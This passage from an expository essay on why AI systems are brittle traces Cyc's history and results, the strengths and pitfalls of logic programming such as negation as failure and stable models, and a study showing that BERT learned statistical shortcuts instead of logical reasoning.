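A programmer at the bank could catch both cases with one line of code that subtracts the years of employment from the age and rejects any result below, say, 14. Cyc would be worth having only for errors that no programmer had anticipated. In a 1995 article, Lenat described a working prototype that checked databases for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. He doesn't report in the article how many real errors the prototype caught or how often it flagged correct entries.

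Errors can also accumulate over long chains of default assertions, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, a hundred-step argument would hold only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the problem and call Cyc's results strong arguments rather than proofs. Cyc shows every step and its source, so a person can check the argument, but checking a hundred steps is a lot of work.

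### Size, money and customers

In 1983 Lenat asked several leading researchers how much common sense there was to write down. They used different methods, such as counting dictionary words or the things a child could learn by age ten, and all arrived at around a million rules. By 1995 Cyc had about a million assertions, after 100 person-years of work. At the Computer History Museum's meeting in 2018, Lenat said the estimates had been too low by a factor of ten. By then Cyc had 25 million rules, using about 1.5 million terms, and had cost about $200 million. Lenat and Marcus put the labour at 2,000 person-years.

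These figures work out at about $8 a rule, which is cheap. The problem was the number of rules Cyc needed, and hiring more people did not solve it. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output usually fell because the work became less coherent. The company had 65 employees in 2018, most with doctorates in philosophy. It hired philosophers because they already knew the kind of logic involved and cost less than computer scientists.

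MCC's member companies paid for Cyc's first decade. American defence and intelligence agencies then provided most of the money until about 2011, and by 2018 all of it came from companies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that selected suitable patients and gave its reasons, and another that looked for insider trading. The second flagged a possible case after inferring that two people knew each other, because an organisational chart showed that they had once sat next to each other. For the consulting firm Accenture, Cyc powered a chat program that recommended things to do at a festival in Austin.

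The insider-trading case is the kind of inference Lenat had in mind, because a rule about office neighbours is common sense rather than finance. Lenat also tried to choose contracts that would add reusable knowledge. A hospital project required the fact that pressure builds up behind a pinch in a pipe, which could later be used for oil wells. But each new customer still needed 6 to 18 months of customisation, including interviews with its own experts, so Cyc had not removed the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

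### An outside test

The best independent test of Cyc was the pilot of Project Halo, which the investment company Vulcan began in 2002. Three teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their programs then took an exam of 100 new questions, modelled on the Advanced Placement tests that American students take for college credit, and three chemistry professors marked the answers. People translated the questions into each program's formal language, so the test did not measure how well the programs handled English.

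All three programs scored close to the average human candidate, but Cycorp's scored slightly lower than the other two on correct answers. One of those two, from the German company Ontoprise, had started with an empty knowledge base. Cycorp's program lost marks on multiple-choice questions partly because it sometimes gave more than one letter. Its explanations were usually correct, but some were over 16 pages long, and the professors complained that trivial steps buried the chemistry.

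One part of the exam went beyond the syllabus and relied a little on common sense. The organisers expected Cyc's general knowledge to help there, but the team led by the research institute SRI did clearly better. This is weak evidence against Cyc, because Cycorp used only some of Cyc's concepts, the organisers thought its engineers might not have managed to use what Cyc already contained, and the exam was still mostly chemistry. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* puts the cost of the pilot at $10,000 per page, so encoding a textbook by hand remained very expensive even with years of general knowledge to build on.

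### The take-off that did not come

Lenat always intended the hand-written rules to give Cyc enough background to read ordinary text and learn the rest from it. In 1995, he still expected this to begin in the middle of that decade. In 2018, he said Cyc would reach that point in less than five years. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus wrote that people still checked each assertion by hand before it went in, and that Cyc's understanding of English was often not good enough.

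Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history based on archival research, concludes that the project failed and that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Liu also blames Cycorp's secrecy and insularity. Most papers about Cyc described how to put knowledge into it, and few described what it produced. According to Liu, Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, and its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that larger companies also sold. Project Halo is a partial exception on benchmarks, but it was a single exam and did not test whether Cyc could learn by reading.

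Some critics had rejected the approach much earlier. In 1991 Lenat and Feigenbaum argued for it in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, saying that a program needs a great deal of specific knowledge to perform well and a great deal of general knowledge to handle surprises. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, replied in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* that they had jumped from a broad hypothesis to engineering details without a theory of what makes a program's symbols meaningful. He thought that a statement's meaning depends on who uses it, when and for what, and that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it represents. On this view, adding more entries to a program's knowledge base would never make the program understand any of them.

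Microtheories answer part of this objection by letting Cyc record the time, place or story in which a statement holds, but they don't give Cyc any contact with the world. Smith would have predicted Cyc's failure to take off, but that failure doesn't show that Smith was right, because Cyc's poor grasp of English would have been enough to stop it from learning by reading even if Smith was wrong about meaning.

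Lenat and the cognitive scientist Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, defended Cyc by listing 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI would need, including explaining its answers, revising its beliefs and recognising the limits of its knowledge. They argued that the chatbots of 2023 did poorly on most of the list, while Cyc had engineering solutions for each item. They also argued that a program trained on text may miss the most obvious facts, such as that everyone believes cats can breathe, because people rarely write them down. They proposed combining the two kinds of system, for instance by using Cyc to check a chatbot's claims.

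The paper explains Cyc's design well, but it gives no test results for Cyc on any of the 16 abilities. It also concedes that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough and that its reasoning is often too slow. Marcus's obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, called Cyc "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation" and said that Cyc's biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary.

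Cyc is strong evidence that hand-coding alone does not lead to a program that can extend itself, at least not with 25 million rules and 2,000 person-years. It is much weaker evidence about McCarthy's diagnosis, because a program that can't learn by reading could still make an expert system less brittle. In 1985, Lenat and colleagues proposed testing this directly by connecting Cyc to existing expert systems and measuring how much better those systems performed. They wrote that if the systems did not improve, Cyc might still be too small. By 2023 Cyc was at least ten times the size that early estimates called for, but Lenat and Marcus reported no such measurement.

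## Is logic programming immune to the objection?

Lenat tried to cure brittleness by giving a program more knowledge. Logic programming changes the form of the knowledge instead. The programmer writes facts and if-then clauses, each with a meaning that does not depend on how the program will use it, and a general procedure derives answers from them by formal inference. The best-known logic programming language is Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille first got running in 1972.

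Logic programs can accommodate new exceptions more easily than most expert systems could. But much of this flexibility comes from how they handle "not", which also lets a program give dangerous advice without any sign that anything is wrong.

### How a logic program finds an answer

Most logic programs use Horn clauses, which take their name from the logician Alfred Horn. Kowalski (2014), in *History of Logic Programming*, gives their general form as

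A0 ← A1 ∧ … ∧ An

which means that A0 is true if all of A1 to An are true. Each A is an atom, a relation applied to one or more things. A clause with no conditions is a fact, and a clause with conditions is a rule. Prolog writes ":-" for the arrow and a comma for "and". A word that begins with a capital letter is a variable and can stand for anything. MYCIN's mistake about cholera takes two lines:

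```
cholera(ann).
tetracycline_only(P) :- cholera(P).
```

Ann has cholera, and anyone with cholera should get tetracycline and nothing else.

To answer a question, the program uses resolution, a rule of inference that John Alan Robinson published in 1965. When the conclusion of one clause matches a condition of another, resolution merges the two clauses and leaves out the matching atom. Matching may require giving values to variables, a step called unification. If the question is tetracycline_only(ann), the procedure sets P to ann and replaces the question with cholera(ann). That matches the fact, so nothing is left to prove. Formally, the procedure assumes the answer is no and derives a contradiction, but in practice it works much like MYCIN's backward chaining.

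Often several clauses match and the first one tried fails. The program then backtracks, which means it goes back and tries another. *Logic Programming* (Genesereth and Ginsberg, 1985) uses a family as its example. Art is the father of Bob and Bud, Bob is the father of Cap, and Bud is the father of Coe. To show that Art is a grandparent of Coe, the program needs someone who is both a child of Art and a parent of Coe. It first tries Art as a mother and finds no such fact, so it backtracks and tries Art as a father, which gives Bob. Bob is neither Coe's mother nor Coe's father, so the program backtracks again, tries Bud and succeeds. The same clauses can also be used to list all of Art's grandchildren or find Coe's grandparents. This partly answers McCarthy's complaint that a production rule holds a fact only as a step in one procedure.

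Resolution is sound, meaning that its conclusions are correct if the premises are. It is also complete, meaning that it can prove whatever follows from the premises. Neither property protects Ann, because the advice to give her only tetracycline follows from the two clauses and could still kill her. Even a complete method can't add advice about fluids, because nothing about fluids follows from the program.

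Prolog is not even complete in practice. Kowalski distinguishes between a search space that contains a proof and a search strategy that finds it. To save memory, Prolog follows one line of reasoning to its end before it tries the next, so it never returns from a line that has no end. Here is a version of one of Kowalski's examples, with three links between places added:

```
link(a,b).   link(b,a).   link(a,c).
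path(X,X).
path(X,Y) :- link(X,Z), path(Z,Y).
```

There is a path from a to c, because the two are directly linked. But Prolog first tries the link from a to b, then the link from b back to a, which returns it to the question it started with. It repeats these steps until it runs out of memory, which is a nuisance, but one that people notice. If the programmer moves link(a,c) to the front, Prolog finds the answer at once. The programmer can also make the program record the places it has visited, though some purists regard this as cheating because it mixes instructions about the search into a description of the problem.

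### One more condition

The cholera rule needs an exception for patients who have lost a lot of fluid:

```
tetracycline_only(P) :- cholera(P), not dehydrated(P).
```

This takes one added condition and leaves every other clause alone. If more exceptions are likely, the programmer can give them a name of their own:

```
tetracycline_only(P) :- cholera(P), not exception(P).
exception(P) :- dehydrated(P).
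exception(P) :- pregnant(P).
```

Doctors usually avoid tetracycline in pregnancy. From then on, a new exception can be added as a new clause without editing the old ones. MYCIN's maintainers, who worked with certainty factors and a cutoff, could not add exceptions this way.

McCarthy (1987), in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program. A rule such as "birds can fly" also has more exceptions than anyone can list, including penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete. McCarthy's answer was nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. A bird can fly unless something is abnormal about it, and the program considers only the abnormalities that follow from the facts it has. McCarthy later called the wider goal "elaboration tolerance", the extent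 to which people can adapt a formal description to new circumstances without starting again, ideally just by adding sentences.

Logic programs handle new exceptions well, but changes of vocabulary are harder. If doctors decide that it matters when a patient became dehydrated, dehydrated(P) has to become something like dehydrated(P, Time), and somebody has to revise every clause that uses it.

### What nobody wrote down

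Suppose Ann is badly dehydrated but nobody has recorded it. Prolog tries to prove dehydrated(ann), finds no clause that proves it, and concludes "not dehydrated(ann)". It then recommends tetracycline alone.

This treatment of "not", called negation as failure, takes a negative statement to hold if every attempt to prove the positive one fails. It is justified when the programmer can make the closed-world assumption, which is that whatever the program can't prove is false. A railway timetable is a closed world, because if it lists no train at 3:10, there is no train at 3:10. Hospital notes are not a closed world. The record would be the same whether a nurse examined Ann and found nothing wrong or never examined her, so the program would give the same answer in both cases. An explanation of the answer would cite "not dehydrated(ann)" as though someone had established it.

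Plain Prolog therefore still can't recognize the limits of its knowledge, and in this respect it is worse than MYCIN, which prompted the physician for missing facts. Soundness no longer helps either, because the recommendation follows only if we assume that the clauses list every dehydrated patient.

The programmer can avoid this by requiring positive evidence:

```
tetracycline_only(P) :- cholera(P), hydrated(P).
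check_fluids(P) :- cholera(P), not hydrated(P), not dehydrated(P).
```

Now a missing record produces a request to examine the patient. Some later languages include a second, stronger "not", which holds only if the program can prove that a statement is false. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz, who proposed it, illustrated it with an example they credited to McCarthy. A school bus may cross a railway line if no train is coming, but the driver should not cross merely because there is no proof of a train.

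Another remedy is an integrity constraint, a clause with conditions but no conclusion. It forbids the conditions from all being true at once:

```
:- cholera(P), not fluids_checked(P).
```

A cholera patient whose fluids nobody has checked now violates the constraint, and the system can refuse to give advice until someone checks.

These remedies expose failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they make the program somewhat harder to extend. With negation as failure, a programmer can add an exception for pregnancy and every old record still works, because the program assumes that a patient with no entry is not pregnant. If the rule requires a recorded answer, somebody has to go back and ask every patient. Like the warnings that Bobrow and colleagues wanted to attach to rules, a constraint also covers only a danger that somebody has thought of.

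### Unfamiliar words and unfamiliar cases

If a doctor records volume_depleted(ann) instead of dehydrated(ann), the two words don't match, and the program again recommends tetracycline alone. One extra clause can link the terms:

```
dehydrated(P) :- volume_depleted(P).
```

But somebody has to write such a clause for every synonym, abbreviation and spelling. Even capitalization can matter. The capital A in dehydrated(Ann) makes Ann a variable, so the fact means that everyone is dehydrated. Most Prolog systems warn about a variable that appears only once in a clause, but they accept the clause, and the program would then never recommend tetracycline alone for anybody. Logic programs are thus sensitive to small changes of input, although not to the same changes as neural networks. For example, adding a thousand irrelevant facts about parking would not alter the program's answer.

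Logic programs are also still narrow in scope. If Dan has Legionnaires' disease and the program has no clause about it, a query about whether he should get tetracycline alone returns "no". This means only that the program found no proof, though it looks like medical advice. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was more informative.

Some knowledge also doesn't fit into Horn clauses. McCarthy's example is canning. A sealed container with no living bacteria inside counts as sterile, which a Prolog programmer could write as

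```
sterile(X) :- sealed(X), not alive_bacterium(Y, X).
```

People can work out from this definition that heating a sealed jar will sterilise it, because heat kills bacteria. McCarthy points out that the Prolog program can't, because it would have to name each bacterium in the jar and deal with them one by one. Nobody lists the bacteria in a jar, so under negation as failure the program finds no live ones and classifies every sealed jar as sterile, heated or not. Testing it on properly canned food would not reveal the mistake, because those jars are sterile.

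### Rules that undo themselves

"Not" can also leave it unclear what a program means. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed a definition that many systems now use, the stable model. It works like this:

1. Guess which atoms are true.
2. Delete every clause with a condition "not q" where q is in the guess, and cross out the remaining "not" conditions, since the guess makes them true.
3. Work out what follows from the clauses that are left. If it is exactly the set guessed, the guess is a stable model.

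For Ann, the guess that she has cholera and should get only tetracycline passes the test. Now take the single clause

```
p :- not p.
```

If the guess is that nothing is true, the condition is crossed out and p follows, so the guess is wrong. If the guess is that p is true, the clause is deleted and nothing follows, so that guess is wrong too, and the program has no stable model.

Several sensible rules can combine to have the same effect as that clause, even though nobody would write the clause itself on purpose. For example, ward A might admit a patient unless ward B does, ward B unless ward C does, and ward C unless ward A does. Three departments might write these rules separately, but together the rules have no stable model. Neither does any larger program that contains them, unless another clause makes one of the wards admit the patient. A mistake in the ward rules would therefore also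 remove the answer about Ann's drugs.

The well-founded semantics, which Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf developed at about the same time, limits the damage by allowing a third truth value, "undefined". All three admissions become undefined, and the rest of the program keeps its answers. Every program of this kind has exactly one well-founded model.

The third value does not help Ann, because "undefined" marks statements caught in a circle of rules, not statements that nobody has checked. No clause supports dehydrated(ann), so both definitions make it false, and the program recommends the wrong treatment under either one. The definitions solved a real problem by settling what a program means, but they do not address the missing record.

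### A statute as a program

The best early evidence in favour of logic programming came from law. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a group at Imperial College London, including Robert Kowalski, turned the 1981 law on British citizenship into logical clauses. Under one section, for example, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if either parent was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth.

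A student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983 without legal help. By December, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the group estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules. The program asked the user for facts it needed, such as who someone's father was, and could explain its questions and conclusions. As with tax software, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck had almost disappeared.

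The Act contains vague conditions, such as being of good character, that no program clause could settle. The group handled these by having the program give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This makes it obvious that a judgement is needed and leaves it to a person.

Exceptions were mostly easy to add. When the Act stated a general rule in one subsection and its exceptions in the next, the group gave the exceptions their own name and added one "not" condition to the general rule, as in the cholera program. Other sections forced the group to restructure existing rules. The Act counts a man as the father of only his legitimate children, but a child can become legitimate later if the parents marry. "Z is a parent of X" therefore had to become "Z is a parent of X on a certain date", and every rule that mentioned parents changed. Sergot and colleagues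 wrote that once there were hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was easy. It usually depended on whether someone had chosen a convenient relation at the start.

Negation as failure worked well for most exceptions but went badly wrong for abandoned babies. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The natural rule requires that the program be unable to show that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. That condition contains two negatives. If both work by failure, the reasoning for a baby with unknown parents goes as follows:

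1. The program can't show that the baby has a qualifying parent.
2. It therefore takes the baby *not* to have one.
3. It has now "shown the contrary", so the presumption fails and the baby is not a citizen.

This is the opposite of what the law intends. The group fixed the problem by requiring the program to identify both parents and confirm that neither qualified, asking the user where necessary. They thought this was adequate for most practical purposes but not entirely satisfactory.

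Translating the Act also revealed an apparent gap in the law itself. Suppose a baby becomes a citizen because its parents are unknown and presumed to qualify, but they are later found and do not qualify. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for withdrawing the citizenship, so a program that reproduced the Act perfectly would have the same gap.

The project shows that modest resources are enough to write a real statute as a logic program. It provides less evidence about brittleness in use, because the group ran only a limited number of test cases and never intended to put the program into service. They had also chosen the Act partly because it was largely self-contained and, at the time, free of case law.

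### Kowalski and McDermott

Kowalski made a general case for logic in a 1986 paper. Feigenbaum had said of Japan's Fifth Generation Project, a government plan to build AI computers around logic programming, that knowledge was important and logic was not. Kowalski agreed that knowledge mattered more, but replied that a poor formalism makes knowledge hard to express and limits what people can do with it. He saw it as an advantage that logic is "all form and no content". Other AI notations had built-in concepts that were often difficult to combine, while in logic people could mix concepts freely and use the same statement in ways its author had not foreseen.

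One of Kowalski's examples came from frames, a notation in which each kind of thing has a form with default entries. The form for a bird might list flying as its usual way of moving. In a logic program, this becomes a rule that a bird moves by flying unless the program can show that it moves another way. Kowalski admitted that Prolog would loop forever on the rule as he had written it, and that programmers would need to transform the rule or use a better proof procedure.

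In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, attacked a more ambitious idea, that of the "logicists", who wanted to write down common sense in logic before writing the programs that would use it. Reichgelt (1987) names McCarthy, Pat Hayes, McDermott himself and several others among those who had held this view. Kowalski is not on that list, and his paper answered Feigenbaum. His argument overlaps only partly with McDermott's, because Kowalski was mainly defending logic as a language for knowledge, while McDermott denied that most thinking is deduction.

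McDermott's example was whether a paper clip could serve as a key ring. The answer depends on facts about wire, holes and bending. Even if somebody wrote them all down, a program would still have to pick the few useful inferences from a vast number of valid ones. One proposed solution was a metatheory, a second set of statements about how to use those facts. McDermott thought that a metatheory powerful enough to guide those choices would just be a program.

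Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought the criticism did not go far enough. Deduction can check that a step is valid, but it doesn't suggest plans or tell good ones from poor ones. They wanted to combine logic with search methods suited to particular kinds of knowledge. They also rejected writing the knowledge down first, because in their experience builders discovered what was missing by running a program in front of an expert. Sergot and colleagues had in effect conceded this, since they saw no alternative to trial and error even when the knowledge was already in print.

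Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that most reasoning is not deductive. Reasoning is something an agent does, so it depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes. Two agents with the same beliefs could behave intelligently or stupidly. Doyle still thought it wise to specify knowledge before programming, as long as the specification included goals and plans.

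McCarthy replied in a set of working notes, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (JMC, 1986). He granted that working out why a soda cup is empty takes more than deduction, but thought deduction was an essential part of it. In his view, critics could win only by finding a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise". The notes give Kowalski's side only limited support, because McCarthy also wrote that logic programming could not supply all the logic that intelligent programs would need.

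Part of the dispute concerned a puzzle that Steve Hanks and McDermott had published. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. Does Fred die? Programs need a default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. In several nonmonotonic logics this default did not settle the question, because a story in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait broke no more defaults than the obvious one. A logic program gets the right answer from two general clauses, which Kowalski gives in his history in a more compact notation:

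```
holds(Fact, after(Action, State)) :-
    possible(Action, State), starts(Action, Fact, State).
holds(Fact, after(Action, State)) :-
    possible(Action, State), holds(Fact, State), not ends(Action, Fact, State).
```

In the program, a fact holds after an action if the action brought it about, or if it held before and the action did not end it. Two more rules are that loading makes the gun loaded and that shooting a loaded gun kills Fred. No rule makes waiting unload the gun, so it is still loaded when it is fired, and Fred dies. By October 1986, according to McCarthy's notes, his group had two new formalisms that solved the puzzle, one of which translated directly into logic programming.

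These clauses improve on MYCIN, which could not represent events in time. But they come from McCarthy's situation calculus, in which actions happen one after another, and McCarthy (1987) notes that it does not cover continuous or simultaneous events. The cholera case involves both, so the clauses still cannot represent it. Other logical formalisms, including the event calculus that Kowalski developed with Marek Sergot, handle overlapping events better.

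Judging by the nationality program, Kowalski was right that a simple logic can express a large body of working rules. But that program applies definitions to a person's circumstances, which is already mostly deduction. McDermott's criticism is stronger for diagnosis and planning, where much of the work is choosing what to consider.

### Learned rules

Could a program learn its exceptions? McCarthy (1987) recalls that in the 1950s R. M. Friedberg tried to make a computer learn by randomly changing its own program. The computer learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy thought this was because a small change in behaviour rarely corresponds to a small change in a program's text. It more often does when the program is written in logical clauses, as the cholera exception shows.

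Inductive logic programming, a field that Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, makes use of this. The learner receives some background facts, some positive examples and some negative examples. It looks for clauses that, together with the background, imply all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Here is an invented set of patients who received only tetracycline:

| Patient | Cholera | Dehydrated | Treatment failed |
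|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes |
| Cara | yes | yes | yes |
| Dev | yes | no | no |
| Eve | no | yes | no |

The learner might begin with "the treatment fails if the patient has cholera", which is wrong about Dev. Adding one condition gives

```
failed(P) :- cholera(P), dehydrated(P).
```

which fits all five. The result is short and a doctor could check it, and five examples were enough to find it.

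Now suppose a clerk recorded Ben's treatment as a success. Ben and Ann have identical facts, so any general rule that covers Ann also covers Ben, and no such rule fits the table. A strict learner either finds nothing or lists Ann and Cara by name, which is useless for the next patient. This is why noise was a serious problem for the early systems. Many learners now accept a few errors in exchange for a shorter rule. However, a rare, real exception can look just like a clerical mistake, and the learner may discard it, which can bring back the unforeseen cases that made expert systems brittle.

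The learner is also limited by its vocabulary, as Samuel's checkers program was. Without a column for dehydration, the learner could not have found the rule. Some systems can invent new relations, but only from those they already have.

### Weighted rules

ProbLog, which Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced in 2007, attaches probabilities to a logic program. Take two independent reasons to suspect streptococcus, with the strengths 0.4 and 0.7 that MYCIN's formula for certainty factors combined into 0.82:

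```
0.4::throat_support.
0.7::stain_support.
strep :- throat_support.
strep :- stain_support.
```

ProbLog follows the distribution semantics, which Taisuke Sato proposed in 1995. Each uncertain fact is independently true or false. Each combination of these truth values defines a possible world, in which the program's clauses apply as usual. The probability of an answer is the total probability of the worlds where it is true.

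| Throat support | Stain support | Probability | Streptococcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | yes |
| no | no | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | no |

The first three rows add up to 0.82 again. The two methods give different answers when the reasons share a source. Suppose there is only an even chance that the sample belongs to this patient. MYCIN's method would halve each factor separately, to 0.2 and 0.35, and combine them into 0.48. In ProbLog, the programmer can write the doubt as one fact with probability 0.5 and make both clauses depend on it. The answer is then 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, which is correct because neither reason applies if the sample is someone else's. However, the programmer has to know that the reasons share a source.

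ProbLog can also express doubt about Ann. If eight in ten cholera patients are dehydrated, to invent another figure, the programmer can write

```
0.8::dehydrated(P) :- cholera(P).
```

When nothing is recorded, the program now gives "tetracycline only" a probability of 0.2 instead of concluding it with certainty. This handles the missing record better than the earlier approaches. But without that line, the closed-world assumption still applies and ProbLog gives dehydration a probability of zero. Similarly, 0.82 is the true probability of streptococcus only if the program lists every way streptococcus could be present.

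Adding probabilities to a logic program makes answers harder to compute, since thirty uncertain facts already produce more than a billion possible worlds. ProbLog avoids listing them by compiling the question into a more compact form, although some programs remain too hard. Later extensions let a neural network supply the probabilities.

### Formalism or knowledge?

When a logic program reaches a wrong conclusion, one way to locate the fault is to ask what a careful logician with unlimited time would conclude from the same clauses. The fault is in the knowledge if the logician would reach the same conclusion, and in the formalism or the procedure that runs it if the logician would do better.

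The original cholera rule is a fault of knowledge, because tetracycline alone does follow from it. The missing synonym and the gap in the Nationality Act are also faults of knowledge. The path program is correct, so the failure of Prolog's search is a fault of the formalism. Canning is also a fault of the formalism, since a logician using full logic could draw the conclusion. Ann's missing record involves both kinds of fault. The nurse left out a fact, and negation as failure turned the omission into a denial, whereas a logician who had not adopted the closed-world assumption would have declined to answer.

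Researchers have made good progress on the formalism of logic programming. Better search avoids many infinite loops, the well-founded semantics limits the damage from circular rules, and probabilities or a stronger form of "not" can express ignorance. But these advances don't correct faults in a program's knowledge, which include most of what McCarthy complained about. Logic programming is therefore not immune to the objection, although it weakens the claim that rule-based systems are hard to extend.

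Language models can now write logic programs from ordinary English, and one trained on medical text may well supply the missing synonyms, and perhaps the exception for dehydration, without anyone interviewing a doctor. But the inference procedure still checks only what follows from the clauses. If the model makes a syntax error, the program won't run, so somebody will notice. If it writes "not dehydrated(P)" where the source required an examination, the program will run without error and recommend the wrong treatment, just as it would if a person had written the clause. A doctor could find the mistake by reading that one line if they think to ask what "not" means there.

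## Are statistical systems any less brittle?

A logic program treats "volume depleted" and "dehydrated" as unrelated until somebody links them. A language model trained on many similar sentences containing both terms will usually treat them alike, although nobody programmed the link. Learning from data is appealing because designers no longer have to anticipate each case, which is where expert systems most often failed.

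Learned systems handle a far wider range of cases than expert systems did, but they fail in their own ways. The most famous demonstrations of those failures used models that companies have since replaced.

### The case for learning

Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that simple statistical models with a lot of data usually beat elaborate models with less. Speech recognition and machine translation were the big successes of language technology at the time, though neither task is easy. The researchers attributed these successes to the fact that people already do this work every day. International bodies and news agencies translate documents for their own purposes, so millions of examples exist without anyone having to interview an expert.

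Such records also contain tacit knowledge. A translator who can't explain why one phrase sounds better than another still leaves thousands of examples of good phrasing.

Answers based on probabilities also tend to degrade gradually when evidence is missing. In the earlier streptococcus calculation with Bayes' rule, two signs gave a probability of 0.73. If the second sign is missing from the record, the probability falls to 0.47, which is weaker but still useful. A Prolog clause that required both signs would prove nothing. MYCIN's certainty factors would have weakened gradually too, so this advantage comes from using numbers rather than from learning.

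Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computing power eventually overtake programs into which researchers have built their own understanding of a subject. Researchers keep building in such knowledge because it helps for a while. Sutton's examples include a 1970s speech recognition competition, in which statistical methods beat programs built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and chess, where massive search won. Symbolic solvers also use search, so his lesson counts against hand-written knowledge more than against symbolic methods in general.

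Progress in speech was slower than this may suggest. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that many speech engineers in the 1990s thought natural spoken dialogue was a few years away, and kept thinking so for decades. Meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. Speech recognisers in the 1990s already learned from data, so learning alone was not enough to produce natural dialogue.

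In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Each training example was a string of symbols that gave the starting board and then the tile to move at each step. Nobody gave the model the rules, so it could learn them only by predicting the next symbol. Bhatia uses the puzzle to explain "jagged intelligence", the common observation that capable models still make basic mistakes.

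### A network that learned the wrong thing

An experiment with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, shows that a system can train on many correct examples and still not learn the task. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to teach BERT logic. Their test problems, called SimpleLogic, consist of facts and if-then rules much like Prolog's, but without variables or negation. A problem might state that Alice is smart and that anyone smart is evil, and ask whether Alice is evil. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and takes at most six steps of reasoning. The adjectives are just labels, so knowing what "evil" means does not help.

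Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT was large enough to solve the reasoning problems, so its size would not explain a failure in training. They set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step of forward chaining, and this version solved every problem up to ten steps deep.

They then generated training problems in two ways. In the "rules first" method, a program picked random facts and rules and worked out whether the queried statement followed. In the "answers first" method, it randomly labeled each statement true or false and picked facts and rules to match. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but some kinds are more common with one method than the other. They trained a separate copy of BERT on each set of 560,000 problems, minus those held back for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of reasoning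 steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. Each network was nearly perfect on its own kind of problem but sometimes barely better than guessing on the other kind, even though the same reasoning method is correct for both.

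Training on both sets at once seemed to fix this. But when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first method, so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at six steps was 55.2%, compared with 95.6% on the two original sets.

This happens because superficial features of a problem partly reveal its answer. SimpleLogic has no negation, so adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable. Problems with more rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "yes". In the rules-first set, the answer was "yes" for about 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of problems with 80 rules. A network can do quite well on this set by counting rules. In the answers-first set, the number of rules is related to the answer in a slightly different way, so the same method leads to mistakes.

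To check this, Zhang and colleagues built a new rules-first set in which the number of rules did not help predict the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. The original network's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this set, so it had been using the count. A network trained on the new set did better than the original on answers-first problems, scoring 68.1% rather than 57.3% at six steps.

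Removing that one clue required generating ten times as many problems and discarding most of them. Other clues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of a rule, and they were stronger in combination. For one combination of three features, the answer was "yes" 99.1% of the time, and balancing it would have taken at least 56 times as many problems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody could remove all such clues from the training data.

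This failure differs from those of expert systems. MYCIN gave bad advice about cholera because its rules were incomplete, whereas the training data here covered every kind of problem and contained no errors. A short forward-chaining program would have solved every problem in both sets.

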